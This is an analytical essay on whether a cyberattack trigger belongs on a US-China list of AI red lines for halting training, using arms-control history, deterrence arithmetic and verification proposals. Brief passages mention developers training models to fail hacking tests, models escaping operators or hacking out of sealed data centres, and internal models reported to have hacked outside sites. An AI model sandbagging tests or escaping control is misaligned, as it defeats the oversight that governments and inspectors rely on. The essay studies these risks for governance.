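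The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a class of weapon, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides kept missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft, along with their long-range forces. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors visited bases and, for thirteen years, watched the gates of a missile plant in each country. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing and fielding a forbidden cruise missile. It also complained that China, which had never joined, had built large numbers of missiles of the banned class.

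Sceptics reply that these treaties came after both sides had large arsenals, and that they capped weapons that could be counted.

Both sides had large arsenals, but they were far from equal. When the Soviet Union accepted a limit in 1963, it had about 4,000 warheads and the United States had roughly 28,000. The 1972 treaty restrained missile defence before the technology had spread, when neither country had a working nationwide system. With its arsenal, each government could still destroy its rival if the rival cheated. A country without the best hacking model has no such insurance if its rival's model can find flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

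Fear may also have mattered as much as the size of the arsenals. The 1963 treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Finke cites Kennedy's reported estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and argues that such beliefs led governments to accept expensive and intrusive inspections. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have had a comparable scare over AI.

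A more serious difference is that inspectors cannot count hacking models, which are files, the way they count missile silos in satellite photographs. During a halt, however, they would be looking for training, and frontier training needs buildings full of chips, so they might find a forbidden run about as easily as a missile factory. The difficulty is in starting the halt, because somebody must first report that a model has reached the trigger. A government that prizes hacking has a reason to hide that result, or to train its best hacking model where no outside institute will examine it, and then the halt would never begin.

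### How likely detection has to be

A government can want a forbidden capability and still decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. The illustrative payoffs for a prized capability are +3 for an undetected breach and −2 for a detected one. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating yields 3 − 5*q* on average, which is positive only when *q* is below 60%. For any gain *G* and loss *L*, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*). Diplomats can therefore improve compliance by making detection more likely or by increasing the loss that follows it. If sanctions doubled the loss from 2 to 4, the threshold would fall to 3/7, or about 43%.

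Since the payoffs are invented, 60% is not an estimate for any real treaty. The calculation also leaves out the lasting value of a breakthrough. A government caught doing a forbidden training run keeps what it learned, whereas one that scraps a forbidden missile loses the advantage it gave. Suppose this knowledge is worth *V* whether or not the rival finds out. Cheating then yields 3 + *V* − 5*q* on average, and the threshold rises to (3 + *V*)/5. If *V* is 1, detection has to be 80% likely to deter cheating. If *V* is 2, it has to be certain, and if *V* is above 2, the government gains from cheating even when it is certain to be caught.

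False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make honesty less rewarding. If a government that keeps its promise still faces a chance *f* of a mistaken accusation that wrecks the treaty and leaves the government with a payoff of −2, its expected payoff from honesty is −2*f* and the threshold becomes (3 + 2*f*)/5. At a 25% chance of a false accusation, the threshold is 70%. The dispute over Lop Nur shows how such an accusation could arise, since the available data cannot establish whether China cheated.

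Time has the opposite effect. The basic calculation treats cheating as a single bet, but a government that wrecks a treaty may suffer for years. Suppose a cheating government gains 3 every year until its rival finds out, then loses 2 that year and every year after, and that it values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's. The permanent loss is then equivalent to a single loss of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in the year of detection. If *p* is the chance of detection in any one year, cheating breaks even when 3(1 − *p*) = 20*p*, so a yearly chance of about 13% is enough to deter it.

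For AI, deterrence depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. If a secret training run would put a country ahead for good, *V* is so large that monitoring alone could hardly deter the run. If the rival would catch up within a year, the prospect of losing the treaty is a stronger deterrent. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, which suggests that leads have been short so far. However, a halt might make a lead last longer by stopping the country behind from catching up.

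A government with doubts about a treaty could also leave openly instead of cheating. Finke surveyed earlier agreements, including the missile defence treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that they mainly set out how a single state may withdraw. He argues that governments are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, and recommends a right to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so the other members would have some time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Finke was writing about a ceiling on computing power, but a government might also accept a trigger on hacking more readily if it knew it could leave.

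### Who should make the concessions

Scientists can judge which capabilities are dangerous, but they have no special knowledge of what Beijing or Washington would trade away. If they drop hacking from the list because they expect a government to object, they give up something a diplomat might have exchanged for a concession.

An item dropped at the start can also be hard to restore. The 1963 treaty, reproduced in Hansard's *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 cc1960-1* (1963), expressly left room for a later treaty permanently banning all nuclear test explosions. Negotiators took thirty-three years to produce one, and it is still not in force. Those who would trim the list can answer that insisting on a ban on underground tests might have meant no treaty in 1963 and more radioactive fallout. That is a fair point, but leaving out underground tests let the arms race continue.

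The signatories of the Beijing list have said more in public about the dangers of AI than about how to bargain over them. After the meeting, Bengio said that scientists did not know how to make future AI systems safe and should start work at once "on both scientific and political solutions", according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). In 2025, in remarks collected by MIRI, Yao warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Neither man explained in these remarks why hacking should stay on a list that governments have to sign.

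The London statement of April 2026 is more helpful. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang all signed it, and Tsinghua AIR published the full text. The signatories treated cyberattacks as the most urgent danger, ahead of biological misuse, and gave hacking more prominence than they had in Beijing two years earlier. They asked governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and delay the release, and they wanted these written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". But a delayed release is much milder than a halt, and their concern was criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. A government could delay a model's public release and still use it for its own hacking.

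The campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not agreed on any. In CIVICUS's interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, a data scientist who supports the campaign suggests that a UN scientific panel could define lines that are technically clear and verifiable, and governments could then start negotiating a treaty.

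In 1958, the Geneva experts told governments what their instruments could detect. Their estimate was too optimistic, but it gave diplomats something definite to argue about. The Beijing list names the dangers and calls for methods of testing for them, but doesn't provide any. If scientists want diplomats to defend the cyber item, they will have to help explain how anyone would check it.

Some Chinese specialists already put hacking on the shared agenda. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, urged governments to define concrete red lines and pointed to earlier declarations on AI, including one that named cybersecurity as a concern. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by researchers in Beijing and Shanghai. In one, Xiao Qian says the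 two countries should work on the spread of hacking tools to non-state actors, and warns that either government could mistake a cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Both worries make sense even for a state that routinely hacks its rivals, because it could still suffer a criminal's attack or be blamed for one.

Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, is less hopeful about military AI and thinks neither side will give up an advantage there on its own initiative. That doesn't rule out a limit that binds both, as the test bans did. But Qi proposes crisis hotlines, codes of conduct and rules for deploying AI weapons, with no cap on the systems either country may build.

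## The case for rewording the list instead of shortening it

A government that will never give up hacking may still want to keep the best hacking models away from criminals. Rewording the list would build on such partial agreement by keeping cyberattacks as a trigger but narrowing the item to cover only what both governments fear. Hardly anyone has proposed this for a halt on training, but officials and specialists in cyber conflict have narrowed similar rules for other purposes. Their work gives some idea of what Washington and Beijing might accept.

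### Four versions of the cyber item

The Beijing item concerns AI systems that can autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks. A drafter could narrow it by actor, decision, target or level. The wordings below are only illustrations.

| Narrowed by | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | No criminal group, terrorist group or private individual should be able to obtain an AI system that can carry out such attacks. |
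| Decision | No AI system should carry out such an attack unless a human has authorised that attack. |
| Target | No AI system should break into civilian infrastructure that has no value for espionage. |
| Level | No AI system should be able to carry out attacks above a fixed level of difficulty, set higher than either state can already manage. |

If the item were narrowed by actor, it would still bar companies from publishing such a model for anyone to download, or from guarding it so poorly that thieves could copy it. But each government could build the same model for its own spies.

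If the cyberattack trigger were narrowed to attacks whose targets no human chose, it would forbid an AI agent that picks its own victims and a malicious program that spreads from an approved target to other machines. An intelligence officer could still point an agent at a foreign ministry and let it work alone for a week. Trump and Xi accepted a similar idea for military AI when they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in decisions, as Lawder and Chiacu reported. The drafters would have to settle how much one approval covers, because an officer who authorises attacks on every bank in a country has decided very little.

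The version about targets would put water plants and railway signals off limits even if the intruder did no damage. It would not cover ordinary spying, including spying by AI.

A limit by level is the only one of the four that would restrict what the two governments' own hackers may build. They could keep every tool they have, but neither side could build anything stronger than the best tool in either arsenal. That limit would be hard to set, because neither government will reveal how good its best tools are. The drafters would probably have to choose a public test, such as taking over a specified imitation of a company's network without human help, and let each side check in private that its own tools fall short. Even this would reveal something, because a government that objected to a proposed level would be hinting that it had already passed it.

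### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

The two governments came close to narrowing by actor in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that their delegations at the Beijing summit were going to set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system, and the US Treasury was helping the country's eleven largest banks repair their systems. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI and was confident of a smooth transition. He wanted to control who could get such models and showed no interest in stopping companies from training them.

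The Chinese account gave less detail. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments, but Malay Mail's source for the aim of keeping models away from non-state actors was Bessent's interview with CNBC. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions the development and governance of AI but not non-state actors. Neither government seems to have published a protocol since. This is a real case of narrowing by actor, but almost all the public evidence for it comes from the American side.

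Beijing has its own reasons to limit the spread of AI. In the autumn of 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export controls, partly because the technology might spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But the way Bessent presented the protocol may not have helped persuade Beijing. He said that the talks would not be happening if China were ahead, and that Washington would write American practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers. A rule about who may obtain a model would therefore restrict Chinese companies more, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that it was meant to.

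In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan), Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, argues that the two countries have a shared interest because if only one restricts its models, criminals and terrorists will use the other's. Chan proposes non-binding common guidelines on cyber, chemical and biological assistance, and an exchange of information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people tried and what they seemed to want. Chan also doubts that either government will accept binding limits on its own military capabilities for now, which is a reason to narrow the item but also to doubt that a halt would follow from it.

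The line between state and non-state hackers is blurred. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the German think tank Interface, describes governments that announce broad aims and let private contractors, universities or patriotic volunteers carry out the operations, sometimes without knowing what those groups are doing. Several of its examples are Chinese. If a government may lend its hacking model to contractors like these, the version about actors forbids much less than it appears to.

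### Putting civilian infrastructure off limits

Chinese military hackers, whom American officials call Volt Typhoon, have broken into power grids, water plants and transport systems in the United States. Elizabeth Vish of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, wanted Trump to raise this in Beijing. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) proposes a red line around systems that have "zero espionage value" and are useful to hackers only for harming civilians. Hackers would cross the line by being inside such a system, whatever they intended. Vish would enforce it with penalties such as tighter restrictions on Chinese imports or the seizure of sanctioned oil on its way to China. She doesn't discuss limits on AI.

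Interface reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It proposes seven "red flags" that mark a state's cyber operation as irresponsible, and treats political espionage as something governments grudgingly tolerate. One of the flags is planting software in civilian infrastructure to disrupt it later. Interface acknowledges that outsiders often cannot tell whether an intruder means to spy or to destroy, and that the intruder can change its aim partway through. It therefore looks for signs such as malware built for industrial machinery, or malware designed so that a data-wiping function can easily be added. Vish avoids the need for such evidence by ignoring intent.

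Her simpler rule has a drawback, because many of the systems that civilians depend on are worth spying on. Telephone networks carry officials' conversations. Interface gives the example of an agency stealing a foreign leader's medical records, which it thinks may not be irresponsible in itself. A rule that covered only systems with no espionage value would leave out telephone networks and hospitals, and lawyers would argue about the less clear cases. All UN members, including China, have endorsed a norm against damaging critical infrastructure, but they have never agreed on what counts as critical. German law, for instance, includes only some of the country's hospitals.

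It is also doubtful that both governments only fear this kind of attack. Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, notes with some amusement, given Volt Typhoon, that a Chinese white paper on arms control condemned an unnamed country for attacking other nations' critical infrastructure. Interface's research concentrated on Chinese campaigns, but its examples also include the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges and malware planted in the Russian power grid. Governments that object to these operations as victims still find them useful against others. Narrowing the item by target removes espionage, but what remains still fails the mutual-fear test.

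Uren doubts that a think tank's list will change what governments do, because they respond to political costs and the risk of retaliation. Washington has had so many quarrels with Beijing that its complaints about Volt Typhoon got lost among them. Uren is more hopeful about another of Interface's flags, the loss of operational control, because governments want the benefits of hacking without starting a crisis by accident. This flag covers contractors who go too far and programs that spread by themselves, as NotPetya did in 2017 when it escaped its intended targets and damaged companies around the world. This is decent support for narrowing by decision from someone otherwise sceptical of such rules.

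### Why a rule about use may not stop training

The main objection to rewording, and a strong one, is that different people can use the same ability against different targets. A model trained to the point where it can break into a foreign ministry for a spy agency can also break into a hospital for a gang of extortionists. If a rule concerns who uses the model, or against whom, inspectors who examine the model during training cannot tell whether anyone will break the rule, so they have no grounds for stopping the training.

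*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by campaigners for such red lines on the OECD's AI policy website, makes a useful distinction between unacceptable uses of AI and unacceptable behaviours. A red line on use limits what people may do with a system, so nobody may use it for mass surveillance, for example, even if it is capable of it. If the red line is on behaviour, designers must build the system so that it never does the forbidden thing, even when a user tells it to. The same activity can fall under both kinds. For example, the article would forbid people to make an AI impersonate someone, and would also require AI systems to be incapable of claiming to be human.

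The objection applies fully to the versions of the cyber item about actors and targets, because they are rules about use. The version about decisions concerns behaviour, although in a weaker sense than the article means. No spy agency would want a system that refused to hack even when its operators told it to. To get both governments to agree, the drafters would have to let the system obey an authorised order and forbid it only to go beyond one. The version about levels, like the original Beijing item, concerns what a system can do rather than how it is used or how it behaves, and inspectors could in principle measure that before anyone had used the system.

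A supporter of rewording can reply that the finding needed to trigger a halt can concern a developer's precautions as well as its model. Auditors can examine a company's security and conclude that thieves could steal a model. They can also put an AI agent in an imitation network, tell it which machines it may attack, and watch whether it attacks others. Both tests can be done before the system is released, and either result could stop the training of its successor. Only the version about targets is hard to test in advance, because a breach would rarely be found before someone discovered an intruder in a facility such as a water plant.

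The most workable trigger would probably halt training of more capable systems if a system passed an agreed hacking test and its developer could not show that outsiders were unable to steal or misuse it. Inspectors would know to act when a system passed the test, and a government could keep a strong hacking model if it guarded the model well. A careful government might never face a halt. That makes the rule easier to sign, but it also means the two states could keep competing in hacking for as long as their security held.

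The effect of the trigger depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The article on red lines puts it on developers, as regulators do with nuclear plants, and concedes that the makers of current language models probably could not meet it. Nobody understands how the models work well enough, and people keep finding prompts that get round their safeguards. A trigger that fires whenever a developer fails to prove its system safe might fire on the day the treaty takes effect, while one that fires only when inspectors catch a system misbehaving may come too late. The article suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them through worked cases. A lower score on the hacking test, for example, could lead to closer inspection and a higher one to the halt.

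Setting the level high does not remove the conflict of interest either. The country that reached it first might want to continue, and the other might reject a halt for the reason McGuire gives, that it would stay in second place. A high level helps only if governments come to fear their own systems by then, for example because a stolen copy could wreck infrastructure faster than anyone could repair it. They may, but so far there isn't much evidence either way.

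### What inspectors would learn

Someone would also have to check compliance, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why that is hard. Two rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. A state could let inspectors in to prove it isn't cheating, but inspectors who can find a forbidden weapon may also learn how to attack the base they are visiting.

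Iraq had suspended its work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed how weak its forces were. The period's most successful agreement limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries.

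Their model shows why a limit by level might be easier to police than a ban. Suppose that a state tries to build a forbidden weapon and succeeds with probability λ. Success brings it an advantage *G* but ends the agreement, because the rival notices the weapon. A failed attempt ends the agreement only if monitoring catches it, which happens with probability τ. Let *S* be the most that the rival can offer as a reward for honesty. If we ignore the cost of the attempt and treat future payoffs as equal to present ones, honesty pays when

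[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G*.

With invented values of λ = 0.2, *S* = 10 and *G* = 30, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 6, so monitoring has to catch at least half of all failed attempts. If *G* falls to 15, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 3, and catching one in eight is enough. Suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch more than 30% of attempts would reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible when *G* is 15 but not when it is 30.

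In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, a limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a rival that has a hundred of its own. A level set above what both states already hold might reduce *G* in the same way, since each would keep its existing tools. The comparison is weak in one respect, because hacking tools do not deter a stronger rival as nuclear weapons do. The calculation also assumes that the rival notices a successful attempt, but a government can keep a hacking model secret for years.

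Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are small and look like civilian software. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) tested a related idea on 24 military technologies, that arms control depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, inspectors have to see a great deal and so learn too much. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology of this kind, including cyber weapons and drones. A general-purpose AI model that can write software, repair it and break into it seems to be an extreme case.

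The versions of the cyber item differ greatly in how much they would expose. A country can look for intruders in its own water plants, so a rule about targets needs no foreign inspectors. A rule about actors requires an audit of how each laboratory protects its models, and a report on the weak points would help a rival steal a model. Inspectors could check a system's real decisions only by reading the records of secret operations, which no intelligence agency would allow, but they could test its obedience on a simulated network.

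The large buildings that frontier training needs are easier to check than a model's abilities. Coe and Vaynman similarly contrast producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons, which takes large plants that are hard to disguise, with assembling the weapons, which many military bases could do quickly. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Data collected to show that no forbidden training took place could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computers, and better AI will extract more from it later.

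Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to see what was kept. Recent work has measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers filterability unproven against a determined state.

### Testing a model for hacking

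A trigger based on level depends on a test, and testing for hacking creates problems that testing for power seeking, for example, does not. A realistic test asks the model to find weaknesses in software that people use. If the model finds a new weakness, anyone who reads the results learns a way into every computer that runs the software. A government could instead test the model on weaknesses the government already knows about, but this would reveal part of its secret stock to its rival. Testers can use old weaknesses that companies have repaired, although the model may have read about them during training. They can also build targets for the test, but the results are then weaker evidence of what the model can do to real systems.

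A collection of hacking tasks with automatic marking can test a model, but it is also close to what a developer needs to train one to hack, since it can reward the model for each success. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns more generally of a "fine line" between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. Sheehan would share a method if it made a model, for example, 25% safer and only 2% more capable. A hacking test might well add too much capability for the safety it provides. If so, Sheehan thinks the two countries could discuss their general approach to testing and leave out the details.

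A developer, or the government behind it, might also want a low score. It could submit a weaker version of the model, withhold the software tools the model normally works with, or train the model to fail. Even an honest result might soon go out of date because, as Daley notes, letting a model reason for longer can add new abilities without further training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties in evaluating another country's model: confirming it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having a test that works. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area within a chip, could help with the first two. The chip would run only software that both countries had approved. It could confirm that the model under test was the one the developer was training or using, without revealing either side's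 sensitive data to the other. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the sealed area would not improve the test itself.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are fairly optimistic about checking compliance. They describe six largely separate methods, so a state that cheated would have to evade all of them. One uses security features in the chips, and two use devices outside the chips that record network traffic or power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. These three are available now, while most of the equipment still needs development. Baker and colleagues accept that states could confirm that a model scored below a threshold without knowing whether the threshold was set correctly. Any limit based on capability level has this problem, even if both governments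 are honest.

The official talks are well short of this. The two countries can share testing methods, as Bessent said they would, without showing each other any models or agreeing on a score at which either must stop training.

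## The case against building a halt on any list of capabilities

People who argue over whether hacking belongs on the list assume that a list is worth writing. Some researchers would instead stop all training above a fixed amount of computing power, or above a general level of ability, whatever a particular model turned out to do. Sceptics of any halt also reject the list, but because they think neither government will stop training, so it hardly matters which findings are meant to trigger a halt.

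### A limit on computing power

MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge of this. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

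The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about three times as much computation to train. To enforce the ceiling, members would have to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²² FLOP undetected in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

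Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. They also argue that governments must halt training before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards they have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. This is a serious objection to halt triggers in general. Removing capabilities from the list doesn't answer it, because testers can find that a model is able to escape its operators only after somebody has built it.

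Computing power is an imperfect substitute for capabilities as a trigger, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After four more years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 81 times as many operations to train today. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, though a few researchers with ordinary computers could do some of that work unnoticed. The treaty's technical body could also pause a permitted run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", so someone would still have to decide which capabilities are worrying.

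Armies and intelligence agencies get no exemption. Their data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners, but inspectors would still have to confirm that no forbidden training took place there. Scher and colleagues admit that this different treatment might look unfair. A spy agency could keep hacking with the models it had, and an army could probably train a small model to steer a drone without reaching the limits, but neither could train a much stronger general model.

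A surprise visit to a suspected site needs the unanimous consent of an executive council whose only members at first are the United States and China. Either country could block a visit to its own laboratories, so each would depend heavily on spies to monitor the other.

### A pause at the level of the best human experts

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2040: Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It describes how the American and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side may audit. Companies keep training stronger models, up to a capability limit that the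 two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Plan A assumes that governments will cheat for military ends. It estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and supposes that a cheating government uses the other 1.5% to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By its calculation, this secret programme would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the plan tolerates some hidden military AI and aims to finish before then. In the plan, governments give AI systems control of nuclear missiles around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems share human aims, so that an AI could refuse an unjustified launch. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

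Alexander says China might accept a halt because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This is a good answer to McGuire's point that a halt would hold China in second place, but it requires the United States to give up its lead.

Even this plan needs tests of particular capabilities, because the models stay in sealed data centres during the pause and their guards have to know that the models cannot hack or persuade their way out. Before the pause, the ceiling would let both countries have models that hack about as well as the best human hackers.

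### Why neither government will stop

On 8 September 2026, Scott Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes the remark and points out that it depends on a prediction about what China will do. If China offered to stop, the US might reconsider or find another reason to refuse.

The following week Bessent said he was open to talks on shared risks. But Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the administration had flatly rejected the AI industry's own calls to slow down. China's foreign ministry had also just pushed back on those calls and warned against "fear-mongering". As far as the public record shows, though, neither government had offered a mutual, verified halt, so neither was turning one down.

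Donald Trump gave a different reason, that slowing down would help China catch up, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). This is a strong argument against the US slowing down alone but a weaker one against a halt that binds both countries, since China could not catch up if it had stopped too. The argument applies fully to Plan A, which is meant to end in a tie. The designers of a halt have to either freeze the American lead, which Beijing has reason to reject, or remove it, which Washington has reason to reject.

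The new dialogue has not changed this, because it includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). But Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries would need to manage new areas of risk as AI advanced, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made the strategic case against a halt in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They rejected as implausible a moratorium that would begin when tests found hazardous capabilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those capabilities and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Taking the militarily useful capabilities off the list would address the first objection but wouldn't make a halt easier to verify.

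Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tries to reach superintelligence first, its rival has reason to sabotage the attempt, because a superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else or, if it escaped control, endanger both countries. The rival could start with spying and covert hacking, and go as far as bombing data centres. Since each side knows this, each should hold back.

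Deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement, which is a considerable advantage. But each government still has to detect the other's project in time and decide when it has become intolerable. If they judge differently, one may attack a data centre that the other considers ordinary. To avoid that mistake, the governments would want to agree on a threshold beforehand, and that threshold would be very like a halt trigger.

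### What the halt itself would cost

A trigger that names only AI systems escaping control passes the mutual-fear test. But the resulting halt would also stop companies from training models that both governments want, such as ones that could design drugs, write better software or plan military logistics. The test therefore has to cover the halt as well as the trigger. Each government must expect to be better off if everyone stops training than if everyone continues.

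A simple inequality shows what this involves. Let *b* be the value a government puts on a year of frontier progress, *T* the length of the halt in years, and *r* the expected cost of a rival cheating in the meantime. Let *d* be the amount by which the halt reduces the chance of a disaster, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. The government prefers the halt if

*dL* > *bT* + *r*.

With invented values of *b* = 1, *T* = 3 and *r* = 2, the halt loses the equivalent of five years of progress. If it cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, then *d* is 0.05, and the halt is worthwhile only if the disaster would be as bad as losing more than 100 years of progress. If the government thinks the halt would cut the chance from only 1% to 0.5%, the figure rises to 1,000 years. A government that pictures human extinction might accept the halt in either case, but it will reject both if it pictures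 an expensive industrial accident.

Deleting hacking from the list does not change *b*, *T* or *r*, because a halt of a given length has the same drawbacks whichever finding started it. A shorter list does make a halt less likely to be triggered, and it makes the governments more likely to be frightened enough to go through with one that is. But neither advantage matters if even an escaped model would not frighten them enough to halt.

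The events of summer 2026 suggest that a capability on even a trimmed list could appear without persuading Washington or Beijing that a halt is worthwhile. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites, which is close to what such a list would name. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to pace development. In September, both governments were still rejecting calls to slow down.

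The argument loses its force if governments come to think that a disaster is both near and grave. They would then be giving up less progress than it seems, because the next model might escape permanently. They could also keep using existing models, since the halt would apply only to training. A government might accept a short halt on weaker evidence. The companies' pauses in July were bearable partly because better safeguards could end them. A treaty that specified what would end a halt should be easier to sign than an open-ended one.

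### Applying the same test to a general limit

MIRI's limit would require far greater sacrifices than a halt that may never happen, since it would begin with the treaty and might last for decades. Hacking, persuasion and military planning, all prized capabilities, would stop improving wherever they depend on stronger general models. By the mutual-fear test, the limit therefore does worse than the Beijing list, which includes only one of them.

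A government would also have to accept this before any model had frightened it. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough, but admit that the political will does not yet exist. If a thirty-year halt cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%, with the same *b* and *r* as before, it would be worthwhile for any government that valued human survival at more than 400 years of progress. Most people would probably value it more highly than that. The main disagreement is over whether the chance is anywhere near 10%, which negotiators cannot settle by adding or removing items on the list.

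A general limit has some diplomatic advantages. Neither government has to reveal which capabilities it prizes, and inspectors can count computing operations without running hacking tests that would teach them too much. Both countries also make the same kind of concession, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead.

Plan A requires less at the start, because the pause comes only after both countries have benefited from AI as able as the best human experts. The project expects those benefits to include economic growth of more than 10% a year, and eventually more than 100%. If it is right, governments would by then have far more to lose from a disaster and less need to hurry. But they would also have spent years improving their hacking models.

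### How long a pause could last

A halt may become harder to keep over time, even if both governments wanted it at first. The economist Li Gan modelled this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Two countries, one six months behind the other, stop developing stronger AI but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Either could restart in secret and move faster than before. At the start of the halt, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months. Its research capacity has quadrupled by then, but the catch-up time only roughly halves because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, which extra chips don't speed up.

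The less time a country has to respond to a secret restart, the more monitoring it takes to deter one. In Gan's model, the agreement can hold as long as the necessary monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. With his numbers, it can last 18.9 months, after which the response time falls below 6.89 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to 25.5 months. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost means the agreement can't hold even at the start.

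Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, from 2035 to 2040, which would be harder to sustain if the two countries were level. A country six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Parity might win China's consent, but it would leave both sides less time to detect cheating. A halt triggered by an item on a shortened list would face the same problem, because chips accumulate whatever the trigger.

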